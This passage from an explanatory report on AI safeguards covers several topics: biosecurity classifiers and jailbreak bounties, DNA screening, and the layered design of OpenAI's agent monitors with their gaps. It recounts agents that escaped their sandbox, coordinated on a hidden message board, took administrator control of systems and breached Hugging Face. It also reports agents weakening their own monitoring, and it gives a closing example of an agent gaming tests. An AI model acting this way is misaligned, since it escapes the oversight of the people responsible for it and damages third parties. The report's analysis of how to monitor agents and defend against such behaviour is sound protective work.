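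AI may have helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

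Participants in both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model, which suggests that much of what they lacked was hands-on skill. Wrong answers were another obstacle. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND later examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Better models can reduce wrong answers more easily than they can make up for a lack of hands-on skill, and the models in the trial are now old. GPT-5 became available to the participants only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was also easier than reality in that participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

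The trial provides no evidence about trained biologists, who may be the more pressing concern. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked several attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* describes the users as scientists. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one user wanted help with a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. People planning an attack rarely apply for grants, so the case may be evidence less of terrorism than of how hard it is to tell weapons work from risky research that somebody is willing to fund.

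### Building a classifier from written rules

Training a model to refuse is a weak defense against determined users, who can look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get a model to answer despite its training. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a beginner cannot tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed, correct answer to each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, and an attacker may already know some answers, so this only illustrates why a safeguard that leaks some answers can still be worth having.

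*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) was Anthropic's first answer to universal jailbreaks. The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. The chemical version permits high-school chemistry but prohibits advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then generates thousands of questions and answers on both permitted and prohibited topics. Software rewords and translates these examples and combines them with known styles of attack, and another model generates new attacks. The developers train two classifiers, which are themselves language models, on this collection.

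One classifier reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the main model produces it. After each token (a short piece of text), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a set threshold. To cover a new danger, the developers change the rules and generate new examples. The list of permitted topics needs as much care as the list of forbidden ones, because a classifier that has seen few harmless examples will block a lot of ordinary science.

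To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an automated grader compared the detail in each answer with what an unguarded model would have given. None of their 113 reports contained answers with at least half that detail for all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

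An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model and used 23.7% more compute. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, while the model's own training blocked 14%. However, people had not attacked this version, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. The evidence that the classifiers withstand skilled attackers therefore came from a different system than the evidence that users can tolerate them. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak after all.

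### A cheap check before a costly one

Each classifier in the 2025 design checked only half of the conversation, so it could miss attacks in which the question and answer each seem harmless alone but not together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the answer together with the question. This detected more attacks but used 50% more compute.

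They brought the cost down by checking in two stages. An activation probe, which reads the main model's internal numerical states and costs almost nothing, scores every exchange. It cannot refuse anything. It only passes doubtful exchanges to a larger classifier, so the developers can afford to make it suspicious. In a month of real traffic in December 2025 it passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. For those, the system combines the two scores:

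final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two make mistakes on somewhat different cases. OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first stage checks only whether the exchange is about biology.

The researchers compared four designs. They counted an attack as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

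| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard, relative to the older design | High-risk attacks found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

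The saving in computation is large and hard to dispute, but the other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the earlier paper, but when they measured both designs themselves, the older one refused 0.073%, so the improvement is much smaller than it first appears. The evidence on robustness is also thin. Testers found one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts, while the older design's rate would have produced 3.7 on average. If the attempts were independent, luck alone would have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is probably harder to break, since testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours, but one attack is too few to establish by how much.

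Specialists working outside the bounty program still found universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage design that lacks the probe, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. The tests also used fixed questions in a chat window, which is not how an agent with laboratory software works.

Only one query in 2,000 was refused, and some of those refusals were presumably right, but the wrong ones fall mostly on people whose work involves asking about biology. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the larger classifier did. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly tests models from ten developers on 542 prompts, which range from topics SecureBio thinks nobody should get help with to biology that should be open to everyone. Most scores barely moved between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic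 model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. Some of those prompts are close to the boundary, so the model would answer a larger share of everyday questions. Even so, the higher score leaves a good deal of legitimate biology unanswered, and a change of that size shows that launch-day tests can be out of date within weeks.

A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes chats that the company's biology classifiers never checked. Anyone running such safeguards needs a list of every route to the model, including those used by contractors and internal tools, and an alert for when a filter stops running.

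### Thresholds in the system cards

A system card reports a new model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain, and then use, known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns new weapons and a well-resourced team that lacks extremely specialized expertise.

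In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it had not reached CB-2. The company acknowledged in the card, *Claude Fable 5*, that this was a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, which it released in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology tasks. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* records that later that month the company treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5.

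The CB-2 finding depends heavily on Anthropic's threshold, which the company has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web reports that the old wording covered AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, while the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic concedes that its models may give relevant groups significant help, which might have been enough to meet the old threshold. One argument for the new wording is that almost any useful scientific tool helps a skilled team somewhat, while a model that replaces an expert the team could never have hired lets groups attempt a weapon when they otherwise couldn't. Still, a company that relaxes a limit as its models approach it will have trouble persuading outsiders that the limit is a real constraint.

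Outsiders have also questioned how Anthropic tests for CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* points out that the company depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of was from May, two generations of model testing earlier. Studies with human experts probably give better evidence, but they take time, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5.

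### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A classifier does not stop someone who uses an open-weight model or no model at all, but anyone turning a design into an organism still needs physical materials. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a biologist's article in War on the Rocks, argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent a virus from nothing or replace the supply chain. Within that chain, checks are furthest along for synthetic DNA, because most laboratories order it from specialized companies.

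To screen an order, the company first verifies who the customer is and whether they belong to a real institution with a plausible need. Software then compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches. Finally, a specialist examines each flagged order. Many matches are harmless because dangerous organisms share much of their DNA with ordinary relatives. The specialist may ask the customer what the DNA is for and consult the institution's biosafety staff before approving the order, refusing it or alerting the authorities. Specialist review is the most expensive step, and a company whose software flags too many orders soon runs out of expert time.

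The comparison works only if a dangerous sequence resembles one in the database, and AI protein-design tools have weakened that assumption. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI to produce more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, heise online's *Study* reports. Thousands went undetected. The researchers then worked with the screening providers on updated software, and in a second trial it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

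The first result is a count across all the variants and the second is a percentage of the most worrying ones, so they are not quite comparable. The team also made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. But, as with a software patch, researchers found a flaw in a defense and got a fix into commercial use before they published, which is rare in biology. The updated tools still start from proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that predicting which newly created proteins would be harmful is a significant future challenge.

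A US federal standard for DNA screening was due to shift on 13 October 2026 from what a sequence resembles to what it does (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*). Eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not issued guidance on how companies should comply. Predicting a sequence's function is much harder than comparing sequences, and without an agreed test, two careful companies could treat the same order differently.

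On 5 November the government issued rules requiring researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that the rules take effect in stages over 340 days. The biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to carry out the policy, would get the money for it.

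The policy does not bind buyers without federal funding. Congress could extend it to them, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the necessary legal text already exists. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every company that makes and sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) examines similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She expects that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers, which would spread screening faster than a treaty could. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to shape the rules.

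### Detecting an outbreak early

If prevention fails, the next best thing is to detect the pathogen quickly. Environmental surveillance involves looking for genetic material from pathogens in places where many people leave traces, especially sewage. Staff collect samples at a treatment plant or an airport and test them in a laboratory. Tests for one known pathogen are well established, and health agencies have used them to track polio and the coronavirus. To find a new pathogen, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in the sample. Most of it comes from harmless microbes, so software must pick out a few unfamiliar fragments or detect one whose share keeps growing from week to week. This method costs more and is much less established.

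Even a modest head start is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, a system that detects an outbreak at one infection per 100,000 people finds it log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, or about 27 days, earlier than one that detects it at one per 1,000. That is more than a quarter of the 100 days that the Group of 7 hopes a vaccine will take.

AI developers have only begun to contribute here. In October 2026 the United Kingdom founded an AI Biosecurity Lab to help detect biological threats and develop vaccines (Moon, 2026, *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*). The lab is also supposed to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, but *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that this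 consists of credits and model access, not cash. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab access to its Gemini and specialized science models. Credits are useful for designing a vaccine or analyzing sequences, but they do not pay for people to collect sewage or for a factory to make doses. The lab is too new to have results.

The startup Radical Numerics has built a model that it says can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a Wired article that Homeland Security Newswire lists. Such a tool could be useful at a border post or a rural clinic if independent tests support the company's claim.

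Several biosecurity experts want more of the money spent on responding to outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 quotes, considers DNA screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccine research and hospital preparedness. Coller proposes a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed, the US program that bought vaccine manufacturing capacity in 2020 before anyone knew which vaccine would work, though he accepts that it might sit unused for decades. Vaccine factories and prepared hospitals would also help against natural pandemics, so the spending would be useful even if AI adds less biological risk than feared.

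## Building a monitor for AI agents

The biology classifiers evaluate a question together with its answer. An agent may run commands for hours, and the harm can come from the whole sequence of commands, as in the scanner episode. A monitor for agents therefore has to follow the work as it happens. Its builder decides which work to cover, what evidence the monitor gets, how often it checks, whether it blocks an action or reviews it afterwards, and who receives the alerts.

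OpenAI has made these decisions publicly at least twice. In March 2026 it described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. On 29 October it described a much larger system, which it had expanded after its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

### Coverage, evidence and timing

A monitor can only catch misbehavior in the work it covers. By March, OpenAI's first system had been running for five months and had used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check tens of millions of coding sessions, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026). About 1,000 sessions had set off moderate alerts, many because of deliberate tests, and none had set off an alert of the highest severity. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. But agents at OpenAI also did other kinds of work, and the July incident began outside coding.

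By late October OpenAI monitored every RL run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal Codex traffic, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It also monitored most work by models it considered more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November OpenAI added that it monitored frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools. Choosing what to monitor by capability is reasonable, but a builder should also consider what each model can access, because a weaker model that can change production systems may do more damage than a stronger one in a sealed sandbox.

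The March reviewer read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. The October system adds the model's internal activity and records from outside the conversation, such as network logs. A transcript may show only an ordinary command to start a program, while the network log shows which machines the program contacted. This extra evidence becomes more valuable if written reasoning becomes less reliable. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He accepts that, for now, monitors could still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts when they saw both the reasoning and the actions.

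How often to check is partly a question of cost. For frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic, OpenAI checks at the end of each turn, when the agent finishes a stretch of work, according to the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit. It also checks whenever the agent summarizes earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Some turns are long, so OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes for this work. The checking interval is only the first part of the delay that matters:

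time to stop = wait for the next check + time for the analysis + time until a person looks + time to decide and shut down

With a check every 30 minutes, the first term averages 15 minutes for misconduct that begins at a random moment. Checking every minute would cut that average to 30 seconds, but it would require 30 times as many checks and would not change the other three terms.

A monitor can also review each action and approve it before the agent takes it. This can prevent harm altogether, but all work has to wait for the monitor, and every false alarm interrupts something legitimate. For training, OpenAI chose asynchronous review, in which the agent keeps working while the monitor examines what it has already done. The company leaves the training reward of a flagged attempt unchanged so that the model does not learn to hide misconduct. Under asynchronous review, the harm may be done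 before anyone learns of it, so some critical alerts automatically pause the affected work during the investigation. Prior approval is worth the delays and interruptions for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending private data to a stranger. Asynchronous review is good enough for work inside a sandbox, provided the sandbox contains the agent until the review is finished.

### OpenAI's layers

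The October system spends little computing power on most sessions and much more on the few that look suspicious. It starts with activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as much as possible even if they raise many false alarms. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. It therefore also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next layer, according to the Spanish-language technology outlet Diario TI (2026).

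Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go directly to the second layer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean they would flag so much of this work that using them would save little.

The second layer is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It checks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It gets the same context the agent had when it acted, because whether a command such as deleting a folder is acceptable depends on the agent's instructions.

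If the reviewer flags a session, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, including parts that no longer fit in the context window, look up what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI uses a security investigator to look for cases that need intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, and an alignment investigator to look for behavior worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger. Reviewers then compare the alignment investigator's reports to find recurring failures.

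For sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and RL runs, another automated stage, the security investigator, compares the transcript with network logs, telemetry (measurements that running systems record automatically) and earlier incidents, then decides whether to alert a person. For other work, the investigator in the previous layer can alert people directly. Human responders then review the evidence, examine the affected systems and contain the damage.

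### Why most alarms are false

An invented example shows why a builder would want so many layers. Suppose agents run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful. The probes have 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and the system also samples 5% of the sessions the probes don't flag. The reviewer has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and the investigator has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

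| Stage | Sessions examined | Harmful sessions passed on | Harmless sessions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 50,000 |
| Random sample of unflagged sessions | 47,500 | 0.025 | 47,500 |
| Reviewer | 97,500 | 8.6 | 975 |
| Investigator | 984 | 7.7 | 20 |

People receive about 27 alerts, of which 28% are real. End-to-end recall, the share of all harmful sessions that reach a person, is about 77%. This is lower than the recall of any single stage because a session has to pass every stage (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77).

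The reviewer correctly classifies 99% of the harmless sessions it reads, yet fewer than one in 100 of the sessions it flags are harmful. This is because the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful, is only one in 100,000. If 1,000 of the million sessions were harmful, the same monitor would produce about 770 true alerts and still only about 20 false ones. A developer that tests a monitor on a collection in which half the cases are harmful will therefore greatly overestimate the share of true alerts that the people on duty will see.

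The investigator makes the workload manageable by cutting the reviewer's 984 alerts to 27. If each alert takes an hour to assess, one person could get through 27 in most of a working week, while 984 would take about half a year. The probes save computing power but lower recall. Without them, recall would rise from 77% to 81%, but the reviewer would have to read ten times as many sessions and people would get about 200 false alarms instead of 20. A developer might reasonably accept that trade-off only for its most dangerous work.

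The random sample adds almost nothing to recall, although it nearly doubles the number of sessions the reviewer reads. It can reveal kinds of misbehavior that the probes miss completely, but only if that misbehavior is fairly common. Even if the later stages recognized every harmful session they saw, finding none among 47,500 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 3 in 47,500. Across the 950,000 unflagged sessions, there could still be about 60 harmful ones.

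These figures assume that the stages make their mistakes independently. Overlapping misses do less damage here than in defense in depth, because every stage has to pass a session on before a person sees it. If the investigator would miss only sessions that the reviewer has already missed, it doesn't lower recall any further, and recall could be as high as 90%. Overlapping false alarms are a bigger problem. An investigator may wrongly pass on 2% of ordinary sessions but 20% of the odd-looking ones that the reviewer has already flagged by mistake, and people would then get 195 false alarms. The builder therefore has to measure each stage on the sessions that the previous stage sends it.

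Harmful sessions may also resemble each other. Suppose all ten belong to a group of agents working together, so that responders who find one soon find the rest. With an average recall of 77%, the monitor's chance of missing all ten is 0.23¹⁰, or less than one in a million, if its misses are independent. If the sessions are so similar that the monitor catches either all of them or none, that chance is 23%.

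Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that detecting misconduct in one session is different from running an alert system across millions, and concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection. The arithmetic supports the first claim more than the second, because several mediocre filters together can reduce a million sessions to a few dozen alerts while keeping most of the harmful sessions. OpenAI's description of its system gives no detection rates, so it is unknown whether its filters do this well.

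### Who gets the alert

When paging is on, OpenAI's most urgent alerts usually reach members of its security and training teams within 15 minutes. False alarms prevent the company from turning it on everywhere. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic page staff only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI therefore reads the transcripts of much more work than it is ready to respond to immediately, a gap that can't be seen from a coverage percentage alone.

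The company is working on a safeguard that pauses an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. At present, an agent may carry on after an unanswered alert until somebody stops it. With the safeguard, the developer would instead lose computing time until somebody restarted the agent. At the false-alarm rate in the example, a company with a million sessions a day would face up to 20 unnecessary pauses daily if every alert counted as critical. Automatic pausing will therefore probably have to start with the few kinds of alert that are nearly always right.

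### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident began in ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well models exploit software flaws. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for answers elsewhere, shared what they found, and gained access to OpenAI's systems and the systems behind two other companies' services. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for some of it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report.

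| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | In training runs, left notes for each other in a shared internal service and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed both |
| 26–27 June | In an evaluation, gained administrator rights over the service | A security tool raised an alert; staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
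| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed evaluations |
| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not detect the activity |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its servers | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 13–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert on 19 July started an investigation, which made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

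OpenAI ran no misalignment monitors on these evaluations. It had also switched off the safeguards that block dangerous actions, which is reasonable because a developer cannot find out how capable a model is if a classifier keeps stopping it. That reason does not apply to a monitor that reviews the work afterwards, because such a monitor does not change the test result. A builder who disables one safeguard for an evaluation should therefore decide separately about each of the others, and should add monitoring where blocking is off.

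The developer could also have known which sessions to watch. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that used an unusually large amount of reasoning also drove much of the activity. Both signs are easy to record, so a monitor could check sessions more often once an agent has spent a long time on a task that no model has ever solved.

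But missing coverage explains only part of the failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs. The staff who answered the June alert found that agents in an evaluation were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network, but they let the run continue. When a second alert came in July, the leaders responsible for the response did not realize how significant the communication among agents was, although another team had seen it in May. A more complete monitor would have given more evidence to people who had already decided, despite fairly strong evidence, not to stop. Developers need written rules, agreed before a run starts, on which findings require them to end it.

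Two nonprofits, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, investigated the agents' behavior separately from OpenAI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although a version of that model had taken part in the incident. One of the analysis agents described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive, and METR judged the description substantially misleading. METR had no specific evidence that the analysis agent did this on purpose. The investigator in a layered monitor could make the same mistake, and the responders would then never see the alert.

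The two groups also tested OpenAI's monitor as it stood on 21 July, before most of the expansion. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal agents' work with models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. Between May and July, about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed. If the same gap applied to all eligible traffic, actual coverage would have been between 68% and 85%. OpenAI's 99.9% figure from March covered an earlier period and only coding traffic, so it does not directly contradict these estimates, but the difference shows that reported coverage depends heavily on which traffic a company counts.

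The reviewers found weaknesses as well as gaps. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and another could in principle have let Codex agents do anything the employee running them had permission to do. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, and that METR and Redwood had not verified this. A week later, OpenAI revised this statement, saying it had corrected most of the vulnerabilities and was still working on one, and METR amended its notice accordingly.

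### A replay and a live detection

To test whether the expanded system would have helped, OpenAI ran its current monitors on the behavior it had recorded in July. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its responders time to interrupt the activity.

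The result is encouraging for detection, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and nobody has published an independent check. The company had also studied the incident to improve its monitor's recall for the same kinds of behavior, so the monitor should do well on this case. The replay also counts time from July, although agents had reached the internet without permission in May.

A replay also cannot show how people would have responded to an alert. Staff received one in June and let the evaluation run. Under the October rules, an alert from an evaluation would page staff only during working hours. The breach of Hugging Face began on a Saturday, so a warning more than 30 hours earlier would probably have reached someone on Friday. If the agents had left the sandbox on a Friday evening, staff might not have been paged until Monday.

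The September case, after which OpenAI paused frontier RL, is better evidence because it happened in live training and nobody knew the answer in advance. The monitor flagged the agent's unauthorized internet access within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. Those 18 minutes cover detection and paging, but not the time needed to decide to stop the job and shut it down, which a faster monitor would not reduce. The planned automatic pause could limit that time if the system treated the alert as critical and nobody dismissed it.

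One success is weak evidence about a monitor's recall. A monitor that caught only 5% of such escapes would still have some successes, and the public would be more likely to hear about those than about the misses. The September agent was also in frontier training, the only kind of work for which staff are on call day and night, so the case does not show how quickly OpenAI would respond to the same behavior in an ordinary evaluation on a weekend.

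### Testing a monitor

Measuring false alarms in real traffic is straightforward, because people can read the flagged sessions and count the harmless ones. Measuring recall is much harder, because nobody has a list of the harmful sessions that the monitor missed, just as a company searching real software has no list of the flaws it missed. To estimate recall, developers have to create or collect cases they already know are harmful.

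Recorded incidents are the most realistic of these. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned failures from a limited internal trial into new evaluations before it restored access to the model. But serious incidents are rare, and each one reflects the model that caused it. If a monitor catches all of 20 independent incidents, its true recall could still be as low as about 86%, since a monitor with that recall would catch all 20 about one time in 20. A builder who uses some of the incidents to improve the monitor should keep others aside for the final test.

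OpenAI also uses simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, which it can produce in large numbers and for dangers that have not yet occurred. These cases may be easier to catch than real ones, because the model or person that writes them tends to include the signs a monitor is designed to find. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model in that family, detected significantly more cases than those built on the smaller Terra and Luna. It acknowledges that part of the advantage came from instructions it had optimized for Sol. A builder would want to repeat the comparison with instructions tuned for each model before choosing the more expensive one.

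Audits of ordinary traffic check whether the monitor ran at all. An auditor compares the list of sessions that took place, taken from billing or server records, with the list of sessions the monitor reviewed. The comparison requires no judgment about what counts as harmful and would show a 10% gap almost immediately. It should run continuously, and a sudden fall in coverage should raise an alert. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have weakened monitoring during ordinary coding work. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet and is assessing whether its models have a broader tendency to avoid monitoring. Whatever the explanation, agents should not have permission to change their own monitor, and a person should have to approve any changes they propose.

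Even with complete coverage, the evidence from monitoring is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that the number of flags may change because users or tasks changed, not the model, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that blocking safeguards hide what a model would have done without them. The absence of highest-severity alerts in March could therefore mean that the agents behaved well, or that the monitor did not recognize or did not see the worst behavior.

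In red-teaming, people or models try to defeat the monitor. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for conditions under which a model misbehaves, then checks whether its safeguards would detect and contain the misbehavior. Outside testers are more likely to question the assumptions of the people who built the system. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitor, and the two worked on site for three weeks with access to internal code, documents and some staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the testers could not disclose the redactions. Keeping the details secret is sensible while weaknesses remain unfixed, but it means outsiders cannot verify the repairs.

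### What other developers disclose

According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Anthropic let an outside tester spend three weeks inside the company on a similar exercise. He was told to imagine he was an evil Claude and to look for a way to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

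METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on that exercise and on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they use and monitor AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The July incident does not quite fit the definition of a rogue deployment, since the agents were working inside evaluations that OpenAI had started. Still, their unauthorized activity continued for 11 days before an alert prompted an investigation.

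METR's report is little help in comparing companies' monitors. Participants could withdraw without public notice and could redact or anonymize what they had shared, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. For example, readers cannot tell from the report whether Google monitors a larger share of its agents' work than OpenAI does.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* describes part of its design, hierarchical summarization, in which models condense long transcripts in several steps before a person reads the result. This lets a small staff follow many sessions, but a detail that one summary omits is missing from every later one. OpenAI's investigators can go back to the full record, which reduces that risk but takes more computing power, and the responder still depends on a model's account of what matters. Under either design, it would be prudent for people to read a random sample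 of full transcripts and compare them with the summaries.

### Monitoring customers' agents

OpenAI runs a version of its monitor on external sessions in which models above the Critical cybersecurity threshold of its safety framework use tools. Customers' sessions contain private documents, source code and business plans, which changes nearly every choice the builder made for internal use.

The external monitor does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the monitor can pause the conversation and show the user what it flagged. Business customers can also have alerts sent automatically to their own security teams. Coverage is also narrower, since the monitor covers only some of the ways developers can connect to the models. OpenAI also honors its zero-data-retention agreements, under which it does not keep a customer's requests or the models'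 answers. Monitoring whole sessions was meant to provide the context needed to recognize a harmful sequence, but a monitor that cannot look back at earlier work may have too little of that context.

Sending the alert to the customer makes sense when an agent has misbehaved on its own, because the customer knows what the task was, owns the affected systems and has a reason to stop the damage. But a small business without a security team may not know what to do with the warning, and pausing a conversation helps only if the person who resumes it understands why it stopped. If the customer is causing the harm, the alert goes to the attacker and may reveal what the monitor detects. OpenAI therefore still needs its separate classifiers and investigations for misuse. A company that builds its own external monitor has to decide in advance which kinds of alert its own staff must see and put that exception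 in the contract.

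## Monitoring a model through its written reasoning

The reviewer in OpenAI's monitoring system reads an agent's chain of thought as well as its commands, because a mistake and a deception can look the same in the commands alone.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to write a function that predicts what a carrier will charge for a parcel, and supplies five past deliveries as tests. The agent returns tidy code that uses a short formula based on weight and distance and passes all five tests. In its reasoning, however, the agent has written: "I can't work out the carrier's real rule. The tests cover only these five parcels, so I'll choose numbers that fit them." A reviewer who saw only the code would have little reason to object, since an engineer who believed in the formula could have written the same lines. Reading the reasoning lets the reviewer see that the agent gamed the tests and that the function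 will probably be wrong for other parcels.

### An informative but incomplete record

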